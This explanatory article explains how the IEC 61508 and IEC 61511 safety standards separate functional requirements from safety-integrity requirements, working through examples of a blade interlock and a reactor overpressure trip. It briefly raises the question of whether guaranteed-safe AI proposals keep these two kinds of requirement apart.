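# Functional requirements and integrity requirements for safety functions, and whether guaranteed-safe AI keeps them apart

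## What are the two kinds of requirement on a safety function?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to what happens around it. For example, a sensor in an electric motor's windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the same windings guards against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to anything. The example comes from IEC (2004), a basic guide by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 specify both what each protective action they rely on must do and how likely it must be to happen when needed.

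A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a spinning blade or a vessel under pressure. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. IEC defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers call that level the tolerable risk. A set of overview slides from IEC (2022) describes it as the risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. IEC does not fix the level. *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000), written at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the factors that go into setting it: regulators' guidelines, the law, industry practice, agreements between the parties involved, expert advice, and the concerns of individuals and society.

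When a hazard carries more than the tolerable risk, IEC advises looking first for a design that removes or reduces the hazard. Safety functions deal with the remaining risk. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one identified hazardous event. The safe state is the condition in which that event cannot happen, such as a blade at rest. A definition in IEC's standard for motor drives, reproduced in a Schneider Electric customer glossary, also refers to a safe state and a specific hazardous event.

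### The blade under the cover

IEC's guide explains the division using a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged solid cover. Operators lift the cover to clean the blade. When they do, an interlock (a switch coupled to the cover) cuts the power to the motor and applies a brake so the blade stops before it can injure anyone. The designer needs to know how far the cover may open before the brake comes on, how quickly the blade must stop, and how certain it must be that the interlock will work.

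The distance and the time come from the hazard analysis, the study of how the machine could hurt someone. In IEC's example, the analysts find that the brake should act whenever someone lifts the cover more than 5 mm, and further analysis shows that the blade should stop within one second. IEC does not show how it reached these figures. Presumably the 5 mm reflects the gap a finger could enter, and the one-second limit reflects how soon a hand could reach the blade.

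The risk assessment determines the degree of certainty required. IEC's analysts consider how bad the injury could be, from a bruise to an amputation, and how often operators lift the cover, from many times a day to less than once a month. The worse the injury and the more frequent the exposure, the more dependable the interlock has to be. IEC expresses the result as a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4, the highest. The complete requirement for the blade has two parts. When the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the system must cut the motor's power and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second, and this safety function must have SIL 2. IEC wants both parts fully specified before anyone designs the interlock.

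In IEC's guide, the safety function requirements state "what the function does", and the safety integrity requirements give "the likelihood of a safety function being performed satisfactorily". The shorter names are functional requirement and integrity requirement. Brown defines the functional requirement a little more strictly than IEC, as a precise description of the action needed to achieve the necessary risk reduction. An exactly described action that is too weak to protect anybody does not meet Brown's definition.

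Either part can change without the other. If the factory starts cleaning the blade every shift instead of once a month, exposure rises and the risk assessment may call for SIL 3, while the 5 mm and the one second stay the same. If a redesign puts the blade nearer the edge of the cover, a hand reaches it sooner, so the blade must stop in less than a second, but SIL 2 may still be enough. Some changes affect both parts. A slower, blunter blade, for example, does less damage and leaves the operator more time.

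An integrity requirement depends on a functional requirement, though not the other way round, because it states the probability that the system will perform a function, and the functional requirement defines that function. IEC's slides define safety integrity as the probability that the system performs the *specified* safety functions, under all the stated conditions and within a stated period. A system can therefore have high integrity even if the specified function is wrong. If the analysts had written 50 mm where they needed 5 mm, an interlock could reach SIL 4 and still let an operator put a hand on a moving blade. IEC made this point in a 2005 set of answers to common questions, one of which the equipment maker Omron reprints in *Is IEC 61508 Only Concerned About Ensuring Safety By Improving Reliability?* IEC's answer is "No", because specifying the right functions correctly matters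 as well as their integrity.

Sources use the term "safety function" in two ways. In the blade example, IEC treats the 5 mm and the one second as describing the safety function, which makes the function the action alone. Brown, reporting on the same standard, uses the term for the action and its probability together, and IEC's 2022 slides likewise divide "safety function" into functionality and safety integrity. The narrower usage, which treats the function as the action and the two requirements as demands on that action, is easier to reason with.

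According to IEC's slides, a SIL is a property of a safety function, not of any single device. The integrity of the blade's safety function depends on everything that has to work between when the cover is lifted and when the blade stops: the interlock switch, the circuit, the contactors that switch the motor's supply, the motor and the brake. If the brake is poor, the safety function is poor even if the switch is very reliable. When one system performs several safety functions with different SILs, IEC applies the requirements of the highest SIL to the whole system unless the functions' implementations are sufficiently independent of one another.

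### A reactor that can burst

Most of the literature on these requirements concerns process plants, where the danger usually comes from a vessel, pipe or tank. IEC's slides give a small example: when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, a valve must open within two seconds, with SIL 2. A chemical reactor gives a fuller example.

A feed line brings raw material into a closed reactor, where it reacts and gives off heat. An ordinary control system keeps the feed and the cooling in balance. If the cooling fails, or the control system admits too much feed, the reaction speeds up and the pressure climbs until the vessel may rupture and release its contents. Rupture is the hazardous event. To prevent it, sensors measure the pressure, and a logic unit compares the readings with a set limit and closes a valve to cut off the feed if they exceed it. The safe state is a reactor with its feed shut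 off and its pressure falling.

IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, calls an arrangement like this a safety instrumented function (SIF), which is a safety function carried out by sensors, a logic unit and final devices such as valves. The equipment is called a safety instrumented system. Each occasion on which the function is needed, here each time the pressure reaches the limit, is a demand. Brown gives a nearly identical example of a function that works "on demand", a trip that closes a feed valve when the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit. He contrasts it with a function that must work all the time, such as a control loop that keeps a temperature below an upper limit, and adds that such functions are rare in process plants. The difference matters because a trip is idle most of the time, so a seized feed valve can go unnoticed for months until someone tests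 it or a demand comes.

The functional requirement on the reactor's SIF is that the feed valve closes when the pressure reaches the limit, soon enough that the pressure peaks below what the vessel can withstand. The integrity requirement states how likely it must be that this happens on a demand. The vessel can burst because the functional requirement is wrong or because the SIF fails to carry it out. If the engineers set the limit too high, the valve may close as specified on every demand, and the pressure will still exceed what the vessel can withstand. If they set the right limit but the valve sticks, the vessel will also burst.

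The integrity requirement again comes from comparing risks. In Brown's account, analysts first estimate the risk from the process and its control system as though no protection existed, then set the tolerable risk, and protection has to remove the difference. The SIF need not remove all of it, because a mechanical relief valve may vent the vessel, and a wall or a bund (a containing bank) may limit the damage from a release. Engineers call these measures layers of protection, and IEC 61508 uses the term allocation for dividing the risk reduction among them. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher, sorts such barriers into preventive ones, which make the event less likely, and mitigating ones, which limit its consequences. It counts the SIF as one type of barrier. Brown's example of mitigation is a water deluge that reduces the fire and explosion after a leak of flammable liquid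 or gas.

Allocation can change a SIF's integrity requirement without changing its functional requirement. If the owners of the reactor fit a good relief valve, independent of the SIF, the SIF may need a lower SIL, but its sensors, limit and valve still have to do the same things. The integrity requirement changes because it depends on the rest of the plant and on a partly social judgement about tolerable risk. The functional requirement stays the same because it depends mainly on how the reactor behaves: how fast pressure rises, how much feed is already inside, and how long the valve takes to close.

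Engineers record all of this in the safety requirements specification (SRS), which contains all requirements on the safety functions and the system that performs them. The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, keeps the pairing from the general standard. IEC (2016) summarises the part on choosing SILs and describes the purpose of hazard and risk assessment as defining the "safety functional requirements and SIL of each SIF".

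### The standards and their dates

*Understanding ISA-84 and Functional Safety in the Process Industries*, a history by Johnson, Dunn and Maggioli, three members of the American committee, traces the standards to the replacement of electrical and pneumatic controls with computers, and to accidents at Flixborough, Seveso, Bhopal and Chernobyl that showed a need for better ways of reducing risk. The committee, at the International Society of Automation, published the US standard ISA-84.01 in 1996. IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in parts between 1998 and 2000, and the first edition of IEC 61511 in 2003. In 2004 the Americans replaced their own standard with IEC 61511, changing only the treatment of systems already in service. IEC (2010) is the second edition of IEC 61508. IEC (2016) is the second edition of IEC 61511, which IEC describes as the process sector's implementation of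 IEC 61508:2010. The guide with the blade dates from the time of the first edition, but IEC's slides of 2022 repeat its division almost word for word.

IEC 61508 is close to a third edition. National committees voted on a draft of Part 4, the definitions, from February to May 2025 (IEC 2025). The final text of Part 3, on software, was on the register for formal approval by 1 June 2026, according to IEC records in the Albanian standards catalogue. IEC (2026) lists Part 1, the general requirements, as still in development, with voting to close on 13 November 2026, the same date as for Part 2. The 61508 Association, which nominates members to the British committee, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development* page). Until then the 2010 edition stands. IEC 61511 is further from a new edition. The product sold as IEC 61511:2026 is a bundle of existing documents, with Part 1 in its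 2016 text as amended in 2017 (IEC 2026). IEC intends to leave that part unchanged until 2028 (its "stability date").

The main changes that IEC lists for Parts 1 and 4 keep the division between functional and integrity requirements. The most closely related change, in Part 1, clarifies the difference between the SIL that a safety function requires and the "systematic capability" of the equipment, which grades how well its makers have guarded against built-in mistakes. The new edition also mentions artificial intelligence, which IEC treats as a class of software technology, in the scope of Part 1 and the definitions of Part 4.

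That addition concerns AI as a component of a safety system. A separate group of proposals, called guaranteed-safe AI, would give an AI system its own quantitative guarantee by combining a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable) with an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks it. These two parts look much like a functional requirement and an integrity requirement. The question is whether the proposals keep them apart, as the reactor engineers do, or use a single probability to cover both the chance that the system breaks the specification and the chance that the specification was wrong.

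## What must a functional requirement state?

IEC's guidance for process plants has an example very close to the reactor with the feed valve. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), which reprints the guidance from the first edition of IEC 61511, gives the sample safety instrumented function as "protect the reactor from overpressure by shutting down the inlet valves on high pressure". That sentence is not enough to build a trip from, because it doesn't specify how high the pressure may go, whether a trickle of feed may continue, how soon the flow must stop, or who may start it again. The guidance then goes through such details, several of which are numbers.

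Clause 10.3 of IEC 61511-1 contains the binding list. It has 27 items in the first edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reprints. The current edition, from 2016, has 29, according to a podcast in which Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of the IEC 61511 committee, explains the clause. The list mixes functional and integrity requirements, with response time right before the SIL, for example. IEC 61508 separates them. The final draft of its Part 2, IEC (1999), has one list for what the functions do and another for their integrity. The second edition, IEC (2010), puts the specification in its own clause, 7.10 of Part 1. Summers' *Safety Requirements Specification in a Capital Project Environment* (2000) makes a similar division for the process industry and lists eight functional topics, including the safe state, trip points,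 actions, response time, and manual shutdown and reset.

### What to measure and what to close

The requirement must describe the safe state in physical terms. Under the guidance, this includes which flows start or stop, which valves open or close, whether pumps, compressors and agitators run, and the order in which these things happen. For the reactor, the feed valve should be closed, and the cooling and agitator should keep running if they can. If the engineers write only "reactor shut down", someone may wire the trip to stop the agitator too, and the heat already in the vessel will escape more slowly.

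A state that is safe for one vessel can also be dangerous in combination with the states of others. The clause covers this in a separate item, which gives the example of several vessels relieving to the same flare at once. Closing the reactor's feed valve might also raise the pressure in the unit that supplies it, and the reactor's engineers could easily miss that.

The requirement must also state the measurement and the trip point, the value at which the function must act. The trip point has to lie outside the normal operating range and below the value that causes the hazardous event, with an allowance for the accuracy of the measurement and the system's response time. The Bureau of Indian Standards text says that whoever sets the limit needs to talk to the people designing the instruments, since only they know those two allowances. If the trip point is too low, the plant shuts down during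 harmless surges, and if it is too high, the valve closes too late. If the specification gives no trip point, whoever configures the logic unit has to choose one, and that person may never have seen the hazard analysis.

The output action needs a criterion of success. The guidance uses the example of steam to a reboiler (a heater at the foot of a distillation column). "Shut off the steam" isn't enough, because the designer has to know what counts as shut off. Cutting the flow to below 10% within a minute may be enough for a heater, while other applications need tight shut-off within a few seconds. In the reactor, 10% of the feed might keep the reaction going, so the engineers should specify tight shut-off. Without that criterion, a valve that leaks slightly could pass every check.

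Functional requirements should also leave out actions that don't prevent the rupture. An alarm in the control room or an orderly stop of the downstream units may help in running the plant, but under the guidance these actions are not part of the safety function. The more devices the function includes, the harder it is to show that it meets its integrity requirement. Kenexis describes the actions that belong in the function as "minimum and sufficient". Marszal thinks engineers often get this wrong because they copy the function from a cause-and-effect diagram, a chart that links each measurement to everything that happens when it trips.

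The logic connects the measurements to the actions. Suppose the reactor has two pressure sensors, and one has a blocked connection, so it reads 30 bar while the vessel is at 45. If the valve closes when either sensor reaches the trip point, the reactor is protected. If both must reach it, the valve stays open. A programmer can't tell from the words "on high pressure" which rule the engineers intended. The logic also includes permissives, which are conditions that must hold before the system allows a step. For example, cooling water may have to be flowing before the feed valve can open.

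The specification must also state whether the system trips by applying power or by removing it. A blackout closes a spring-loaded feed valve that needs power to stay open, but if the valve needs power to close, the blackout can stop the cooling pump and disable the protection at the same time. Part 1 permits equipment that doesn't go to the safe state when power is lost, but the designers must then detect a broken circuit, detect the loss of power and provide a back-up supply.

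### Ten seconds available, five seconds used

Now some numbers for the reactor. The vessel can withstand 50 bar. Once control is lost, the pressure rises by at most 1 bar per second. The engineers set the trip point at 40 bar, so the pressure needs at least 10 seconds to get from there to the limit. Sensing, logic and valve closure take 5 seconds in all. The valve is therefore shut when the pressure is at 45 bar or less, and if the rise stops there, 5 bar remain in hand. The condition the engineers have to meet is

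trip point + (fastest rise × response time) < vessel limit

which here gives 40 + (1 × 5) = 45, below 50.

Suppose somebody moves the trip point to 47 bar, perhaps because the plant keeps shutting down over harmless surges (the standard has a separate item for the rate of such spurious trips). At the fastest pressure rise, the vessel now passes its limit 3 seconds after the trip point is reached, but the valve still takes 5 seconds to close. This happens even though the sensor read the right pressure, the logic unit sent its signal on time, and the valve moved as fast as its maker specified. A more dependable valve or a second sensor would not help, and a calculation of PFDavg, which counts failures of the equipment to respond, would not show the fault.

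The function fails on every demand in which the pressure rises at the full rate, but on gentler ones it may succeed:

| Trip point | Time left at 1 bar/s | Pressure when the valve is shut, at 1 bar/s | Same, at 0.5 bar/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bar | 10 s | 45 bar | 42.5 bar |
| 45 bar | 5 s | 50 bar | 47.5 bar |
| 47 bar | 3 s | 52 bar | 49.5 bar |

If most upsets are slow, the 47 bar trip could work for years. Operators would see the valve close and the pressure fall, and would have no reason to doubt the setting.

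Engineers often call these 10 seconds the process safety time, and *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) also uses the term for the time from the trip point to the hazardous event. But the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 measures it from an earlier point, when something fails in the process or its control system, until the hazardous event would occur if the SIF did nothing. In Marszal's example, a reactor's coolant pump stops. The coolant keeps moving for a while, heat builds up slowly, and the temperature has to leave its normal range and then reach the trip point before the safety function can detect that anything is wrong.

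The difference can be large. Suppose the reactor normally runs at 25 bar. After the cooling fails, the pressure holds for 20 seconds, then takes 15 seconds to reach 40 bar and 10 more to reach 50. The process safety time in IEC's sense is 45 seconds, but the SIF can use only the last 10. Someone who compared the speed of the equipment with the 45 seconds might accept a valve that takes half a minute. A note to the definition warns that the SIF has to detect the failure and finish its action in time. Still, according to Kenexis, the committee found so much confusion that it plans to use a new term in this item, maximum equipment response time, which starts at the trip point. In the reactor example, that time is 10 seconds.

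Marszal also objects to giving a single response time for the whole SIF, because the valve maker needs to know how fast the valve must move and the programmer needs a limit for the logic unit. His firm's standard text allows one second for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve, since valves take about one second per inch of diameter by his rule of thumb. The firm then confirms each function individually. That step would be necessary here, because a SIF that used all 10 seconds would finish closing the valve just as the reactor reached 50 bar. The reactor's 5 seconds could be split into half a second for sensing, half a second for logic and four seconds for a four-inch valve. If the plant later fitted a ten-inch valve, the total would rise to about 11 seconds, which is too slow to protect the reactor.

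Valves and sensors also slow down with age. A common rule of thumb keeps the response time below half of the time available, and the reactor's 5 seconds is right at that limit. Dearden explains that the other half leaves room for the response time to grow between overhauls. Over ten years, that is enough for compound growth of about 7% a year, which would take the reactor's response time from 5 seconds to 10. For clean duties he suggests 2% a year, which gives about 6 seconds after ten years. At 5% a year over twenty years, the response time reaches 13.6 seconds. Dearden offers his growth figures "for want of anything better" and wants plants to replace them with measurements. Marszal doesn't accept the rule of half either, since the function only has to respond in less than the time available.

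Taken literally, two examples in IEC's guidance describe a SIF that could work as specified and still not achieve the aim of its safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards reprint illustrates a safety function as preventing the pressure in a certain vessel from exceeding 100 bar, and the SIF derived from such a function as closing a valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in the same vessel reaches 100 bar. Unless the pressure stops rising the moment the trip operates, it will exceed 100 bar while the valve is closing. The examples are probably there only to show the difference between an aim and an action. The vessel may well withstand more than 100 bar, and a few pages later the guidance puts the trip point below the hazardous value.

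### Start-up, the push button and the reset

The 40 bar and 5 second figures apply to normal operation. The specification must also list the plant's other modes, such as start-up, shutdown and maintenance, and identify which functions each mode needs. IEC includes reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions in the list and notes that some modes may need extra safety functions. During start-up, for example, the reactor might hold more unreacted material than usual, and the pressure might climb faster than 1 bar per second. A trip specified only for normal operation would then be too slow when operators are most likely to need it.

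Technicians may have to bypass a sensor to test it while the plant runs. The engineers therefore have to specify how a bypass works, for instance with a key lock or a password, and how it will be cleared. Otherwise a technician can leave the bypass on and the reactor unprotected.

Unless the specification directs otherwise, Part 1, in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, also requires a manual way to shut the plant down, such as an emergency push button, that works independently of the logic unit. The guidance adds that engineers should state whether the button is in the control room or out in the plant. If they leave this out, an installer may route the button through the logic unit to save cable, and one fault can then disable both the automatic trip and the manual one.

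After a trip, Part 1 requires the system to hold the process in the safe state until somebody resets it, again unless the specification directs otherwise. Without this requirement, the reactor's valve would close at 40 bar, then reopen when the pressure dropped to 39 and let fresh feed into a vessel that still has no cooling. The cycle could repeat many times, adding more material that can react each time.

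A functional requirement must also state what the SIF does when it finds a fault in itself. A pressure transmitter can be built so that when it fails, its signal goes toward the trip value, which closes the valve, or away from it, which leaves the reactor running without a valid pressure reading. In the second case the guidance calls for an alarm and an operator trained to have the transmitter repaired. If the reactor depends on that single sensor, the plant can either go to a safe state or keep running while technicians repair the sensor within a stated time, provided other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the working SIF did. A full shutdown isn't always the best response. For a Claus reactor, which recovers sulphur, Kenexis says that isolating the oxygen is better than tripping the whole unit.

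### What a test can show

IEC says safety requirements should be clear, precise and verifiable, among other things, and its general standard adds "unambiguous" and "testable". "Close the feed on high pressure" isn't verifiable because it gives neither a pressure nor a time limit. A verifiable version would be "Close the feed valve, with tight shut-off, within 5 seconds of the pressure at the sensor reaching 40 bar". A technician can apply 40 bar to the sensor with a hand pump, time the valve and check it for leaks. If the valve takes 7 seconds to close, the system doesn't meet the requirement.

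Such tests compare the system with its specification. Bill Mostia, an engineer writing in Control Global, describes the SRS as the document engineers use to verify the design and, before start-up, to validate the finished system. If the SRS specifies 47 bar, and the valve closes tightly in 5 seconds when the technician applies that pressure, the system passes, and it would pass again every year. The test shows that the valve does what the SRS requires, but it can't show that 47 bar is the right number.

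Checking the SRS itself can catch somewhat more errors. In the general standard, verification means testing the output of each phase for correctness and consistency with its inputs, which for the SRS come from the hazard analysis and the allocation of risk reduction. If the hazard analysis records a rise of 1 bar per second, a reviewer who does the arithmetic will see that 47 bar cannot be right. If the analysts wrongly recorded 0.5 bar per second, the same reviewer will get 49.5 bar, which is below the limit, find the documents consistent, and approve a trip point at which the reactor can still burst.

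Somebody therefore has to compare the SRS with the plant. Summers relies on a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through what could go wrong using the nearly finished drawings, then uses the draft SRS to check that the plant is adequately protected against each hazard. She also counts what chemists learn from early research and pilot plants as an input to the SRS, which could supply a real figure for the pressure rise. The guidance distinguishes two kinds of outside check. Functional safety assessors judge whether the provisions for safety are adequate, while auditors determine whether people followed the procedures and need not judge the quality of the work. An audit could therefore find no fault with the paperwork for the 47 bar trip even if the requirement itself were wrong.

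The reactor's requirement of 40 bar and 5 seconds is adequate only if several things are true of the plant:

- The vessel really withstands 50 bar, including after years of corrosion and at the temperature of a runaway reaction.
- The pressure never rises faster than 1 bar per second between 40 and 50 bar, in any mode. At 2 bar per second the whole margin is gone.
- The sensor shows the pressure in the vessel, promptly and accurately. If it reads 1 bar low, the trip comes at 41 bar and a second is lost.
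- Closing this one valve stops the rise. A second feed line would defeat it, and unreacted material already inside must add less than the 5 bar in hand.
- The valve can close against the flow and pressure of a real upset, which may be harder than closing during a test.

The sensor and the valve belong to the SIF, but the strength of the vessel, the speed of the pressure rise and the number of feed lines do not, and they can change without anyone touching the SIF. The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint calls for periodic reviews of the assumptions behind the SRS. Its two examples, the failure rates of components and the rate of demands, are both assumptions about integrity. The speed of the pressure rise needs the same review, because a larger feed pump or a more active catalyst could double it while the valve kept passing its 5-second test.

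## What does an integrity requirement demand besides a number?

Engineers use the rate of demands and the failure rates of components to set and check an integrity requirement, and IEC advises plants to review both figures. The requirement involves more than the resulting number, because the standards also restrict which equipment designers may choose and how people specify, program and test it.

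The first edition of IEC 61511, in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, defines safety integrity as a probability, as do IEC's slides. The 2016 edition refers instead to the system's ability to perform the SIF as and when required, as quoted by Lundteigen (2026) in *Functional Safety*, lecture material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The new wording fits the standard better, because IEC had already conceded in a note to the old definition that safety integrity depends on many factors that nobody can quantify accurately.

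### Four bands and two measures

For a SIF that acts on demand, engineers use PFDavg, the average probability that the function fails dangerously when a demand comes. For a function that has to act more than about once a year, or all the time, they use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, usually shortened to PFH. Each SIL is a band on both scales:

| SIL | PFDavg | Risk reduction (1 ÷ PFDavg) | Dangerous failures per hour |
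|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The hourly scale exists because testing helps little when demands are frequent. If a valve seizes and the next demand comes within days, it comes before a technician finds the fault, so nearly every dangerous failure ends in the hazardous event. The two scales still match roughly. In their lecture slides *Concepts and Requirements*, Lundteigen and Rausand round a year to 10,000 hours. A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour over that time gives 0.01, the upper limit of SIL 2 on the other scale.

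A function with a PFDavg above 0.1 has no SIL. Under IEC 61511, designers should avoid SIL 4, the highest level, where they reasonably can, for example by making the process safer. This is because SIL 4 is hard to achieve and to maintain for the life of the plant. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule it out as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions are SIL 4.

### The reactor's target is one failure in 200

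Suppose the pressure in the reactor reaches the trip point about once in ten years, a demand rate of 0.1 a year, and that without protection each demand would end in a rupture. The owners will tolerate a rupture frequency of 0.0005 a year. That is once in 2,000 years for one vessel, though a company with 200 such reactors would expect a rupture every ten years. The calculation is

rupture frequency = demand rate × PFDavg

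so 0.1 × PFDavg must not exceed 0.0005, and PFDavg must not exceed 0.005. The SIF may fail on at most one demand in 200, which puts it in the SIL 2 band.

The demand rate in this calculation is somewhat low. IEC 61511 doesn't let analysts assume that an ordinary control system causes demands less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is 0.088 a year. A total of 0.1 a year leaves only 0.012, or once in about 80 years, for lost cooling and everything else. If cooling alone failed once in ten years, the demand rate would be about 0.2 a year and the target would drop to 0.0025, which is still in SIL 2.

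If a relief valve opened properly nine times out of ten, the SIF's PFDavg could rise to 0.05, which is SIL 1, as long as the valve and the SIF fail independently. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, IEC's example of something for designers to check is whether the same plugging could affect both the relief valves and the SIF's sensors. If the reactor's contents can solidify in both the relief line and the sensor's connection, the engineers can't simply multiply the two failure probabilities.

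The calculation also assumes that a working SIF always prevents the rupture. Fowler (2022) argues in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* that analysts must first work out how much risk would remain if the safety function never failed, because they can't learn this by studying its failures. Suppose that on one demand in 500 the pressure rises too fast even for a working valve. Ruptures would then occur 0.0002 times a year with a perfect SIF, leaving 0.0003 for its failures, and the target would tighten from 0.005 to 0.003. Fowler also counts the risk that a function adds by acting when it shouldn't. For example, the reactor's valve could close for no reason and raise the pressure upstream.

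IEC does not require numerical risk targets. Analysts may use a graphical method that yields only a SIL, and any value in that SIL's band then meets the target. For the reactor, any PFDavg below 0.01 would be acceptable, which would permit almost 0.001 ruptures a year, twice what the owners tolerate.

### One sensor, one valve, one test a year

The simplest design has a single channel with one sensor, one logic unit and one valve. The equipment monitors itself and detects some dangerous failures immediately. Others, such as a seized valve, stay hidden until a proof test, and these matter most here. Suppose the hidden failures occur at a rate of 0.000001 per hour for the whole channel, or about once in 114 years.

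Just after a successful test, the probability that the channel has a hidden failure is zero. It then grows almost in proportion to time, and just before the next test it equals the failure rate times the test interval. The average is half of that:

PFDavg ≈ dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

With yearly tests the interval is 8,760 hours, and 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 gives 0.0044, which is below the target of 0.005, so the design passes. With a test every two years the result is 0.0088, which is still inside the SIL 2 band but over the target. The reactor would then rupture about once in 1,100 years, instead of once in 2,000 as the owners asked. IEC 61511 requires the calculated probability to meet the target in the SRS, so testing every two years fails if the SRS gives 0.005 and passes if it gives only "SIL 2", which is a good reason to write the number into the specification.

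The formula holds only if the test finds every hidden fault and somebody repairs it at once. A technician who applies 40 bar to the sensor with a hand pump checks the sensor, the logic and the valve, but not the connection between the sensor and the vessel, which may be blocked. The IEC describes an end-to-end test as running from the process fluid at the sensor to the process fluid at the valve. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the dangerous failures, and those stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years, PFDavg becomes 0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.044, or about 0.0083, and the plant misses its target.

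The failure rate needs evidence too. IEC 61511 calls for enough experience in the same environment to demonstrate the claimed rate with at least 70% confidence. If there have been no failures, demonstrating a rate of 0.000001 per hour takes about 1.2 million hours of operation, which is 137 years for one channel or about sixteen months for a hundred channels.

Lundteigen and Rausand therefore distinguish a required SIL, which comes from the risk analysis, from a claimed SIL, which comes from design calculations, and an achieved SIL, which comes from operating records. If the reactor's records show twice the expected failure rate, the probability of failure on demand goes back to 0.0088, just as it would if the plant tested half as often.

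### Passing the sum with too little equipment

The single channel meets the numerical target with yearly testing but may still be unacceptable, because the standards also set a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of dangerous faults a part of the system must be able to have and still do its job. One feed valve has a fault tolerance of zero. Two valves in the same line, either of which can stop the feed, have a fault tolerance of one.

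In the first edition of IEC 61511, sensors and valves in a SIL 2 function need a fault tolerance of one, and a higher one if most of their failures are both dangerous and hidden. Designers may reduce the required fault tolerance by one if they chose the device based on previous use, users can adjust only process settings such as the measuring range, and a password or jumper protects those settings. The reactor can therefore have a single valve only if that type of valve has a documented history of use.

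IEC 61508 offers two other routes to the minimum. The route that Lundteigen explains in most detail uses the safe failure fraction, the share of a device's failures that are either safe or detected:

safe failure fraction = (safe + dangerous detected) ÷ (safe + dangerous detected + dangerous undetected)

In her SIL 2 example, the designers may use a single simple valve with a fraction of 62% and a single logic unit with 95%. The pressure transmitter has 85%, but IEC is stricter with complex devices, whose failures are harder to predict, so the design needs a second transmitter. The alternative route replaces the fraction with a requirement for extensive field data. It allows a single transmitter for a SIL 2 function with infrequent demands, but the designers must use cautious failure rates, which may raise the PFDavg so much that they need the second transmitter anyway.

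The safe failure fraction can rise when a device gets worse. A valve with 40 safe failures for every 60 hidden dangerous ones has a fraction of 40%. If a worse version of the same valve also closes for no reason 100 more times, its fraction is 70%, and it may now serve alone in a SIL 2 function even though it is no less likely to stick open.

The minimum partly protects against errors in the calculated PFD. IEC set it because designers make many assumptions and failure rates are uncertain, according to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text. Lundteigen calls the rules "brake pads" on trust in PFD calculations, since an optimistic failure rate can make an overly simple design look adequate.

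Extra equipment also lowers the average probability of failure, but failures with a shared cause limit the gain. If the reactor has two complete channels that fail independently, the average probability that both have failed is (0.00876)² ÷ 3, or about 0.00003. If one dangerous failure in ten disables both channels at once, perhaps through the same corrosive vapour, that adds 0.00044. Shared causes then account for nearly all of the total, and a third identical channel would hardly help.

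### Mistakes don't wear out

Suppose the programmer of the reactor's logic unit wants to keep faulty sensors from shutting down the plant, and makes the program ignore any reading that climbs by more than 0.8 bar in a second. In most upsets the pressure rises more slowly than that, and the valve closes. When the pressure rises at 1 bar per second, the program ignores every reading and the valve stays open. A technician who tests the system by raising the pressure slowly with a hand pump will never find the error. A second logic unit running the same program would fail at the same moment.

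This is a systematic failure, and only a change to the design, manufacture, procedures or documents can remove it. Replacing the logic unit with a new one of the same kind would not help. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, and they occur at predictable rates across many devices, though nobody can predict when a particular device will fail.

IEC divides safety integrity along the same line. Hardware safety integrity concerns random failures, and engineers calculate it as above. Systematic safety integrity concerns built-in mistakes and, according to a note in IEC 61511, "cannot usually be quantified". The notes to the definition of safety integrity still tell engineers to consider all causes of failure, including software. So the integrity requirement covers programming errors, but the PFDavg calculation leaves them out.

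Lundteigen and Rausand argue that a safety function needs a SIL as well as a reliability target because PFD and PFH mainly cover hardware, which isn't enough for a system full of software. They split a SIL requirement into hardware, software and systematic integrity, and a system must satisfy all three at the required level. Fowler similarly sees the SIL as a way to match the rigour of the work, and hence people's confidence in it, to the risk.

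IEC (2010) grades software techniques by the systematic capability the software needs, meaning its protection against built-in mistakes. Lundteigen reproduces a similar table for the design of the whole system. Project management with firm rules is mandatory at every SIL, but its required effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 and SIL 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Dividing the system into small modules with clear interfaces is "highly recommended" throughout, so a designer who skips it must explain why. Designers must also use at least one of these measures: well-tried components, semi-formal diagrams, checklists, simulation, inspections, or formal methods, which describe and check the design mathematically.

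The process-industry standard makes fewer distinctions between integrity levels. Its first edition applies the same rules to application software from SIL 1 to SIL 3, provided the programmer uses one of the restricted languages typical of industrial controllers.

Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, a set of German software guidelines, finds the technique lists in Part 3 of the standard badly sorted. The lists include both "reliability block diagrams", which is one particular calculation, and "formal methods", which covers hundreds of techniques, from ways of writing a specification to ways of checking machine code. An engineer who reports using formal methods therefore tells an assessor very little.

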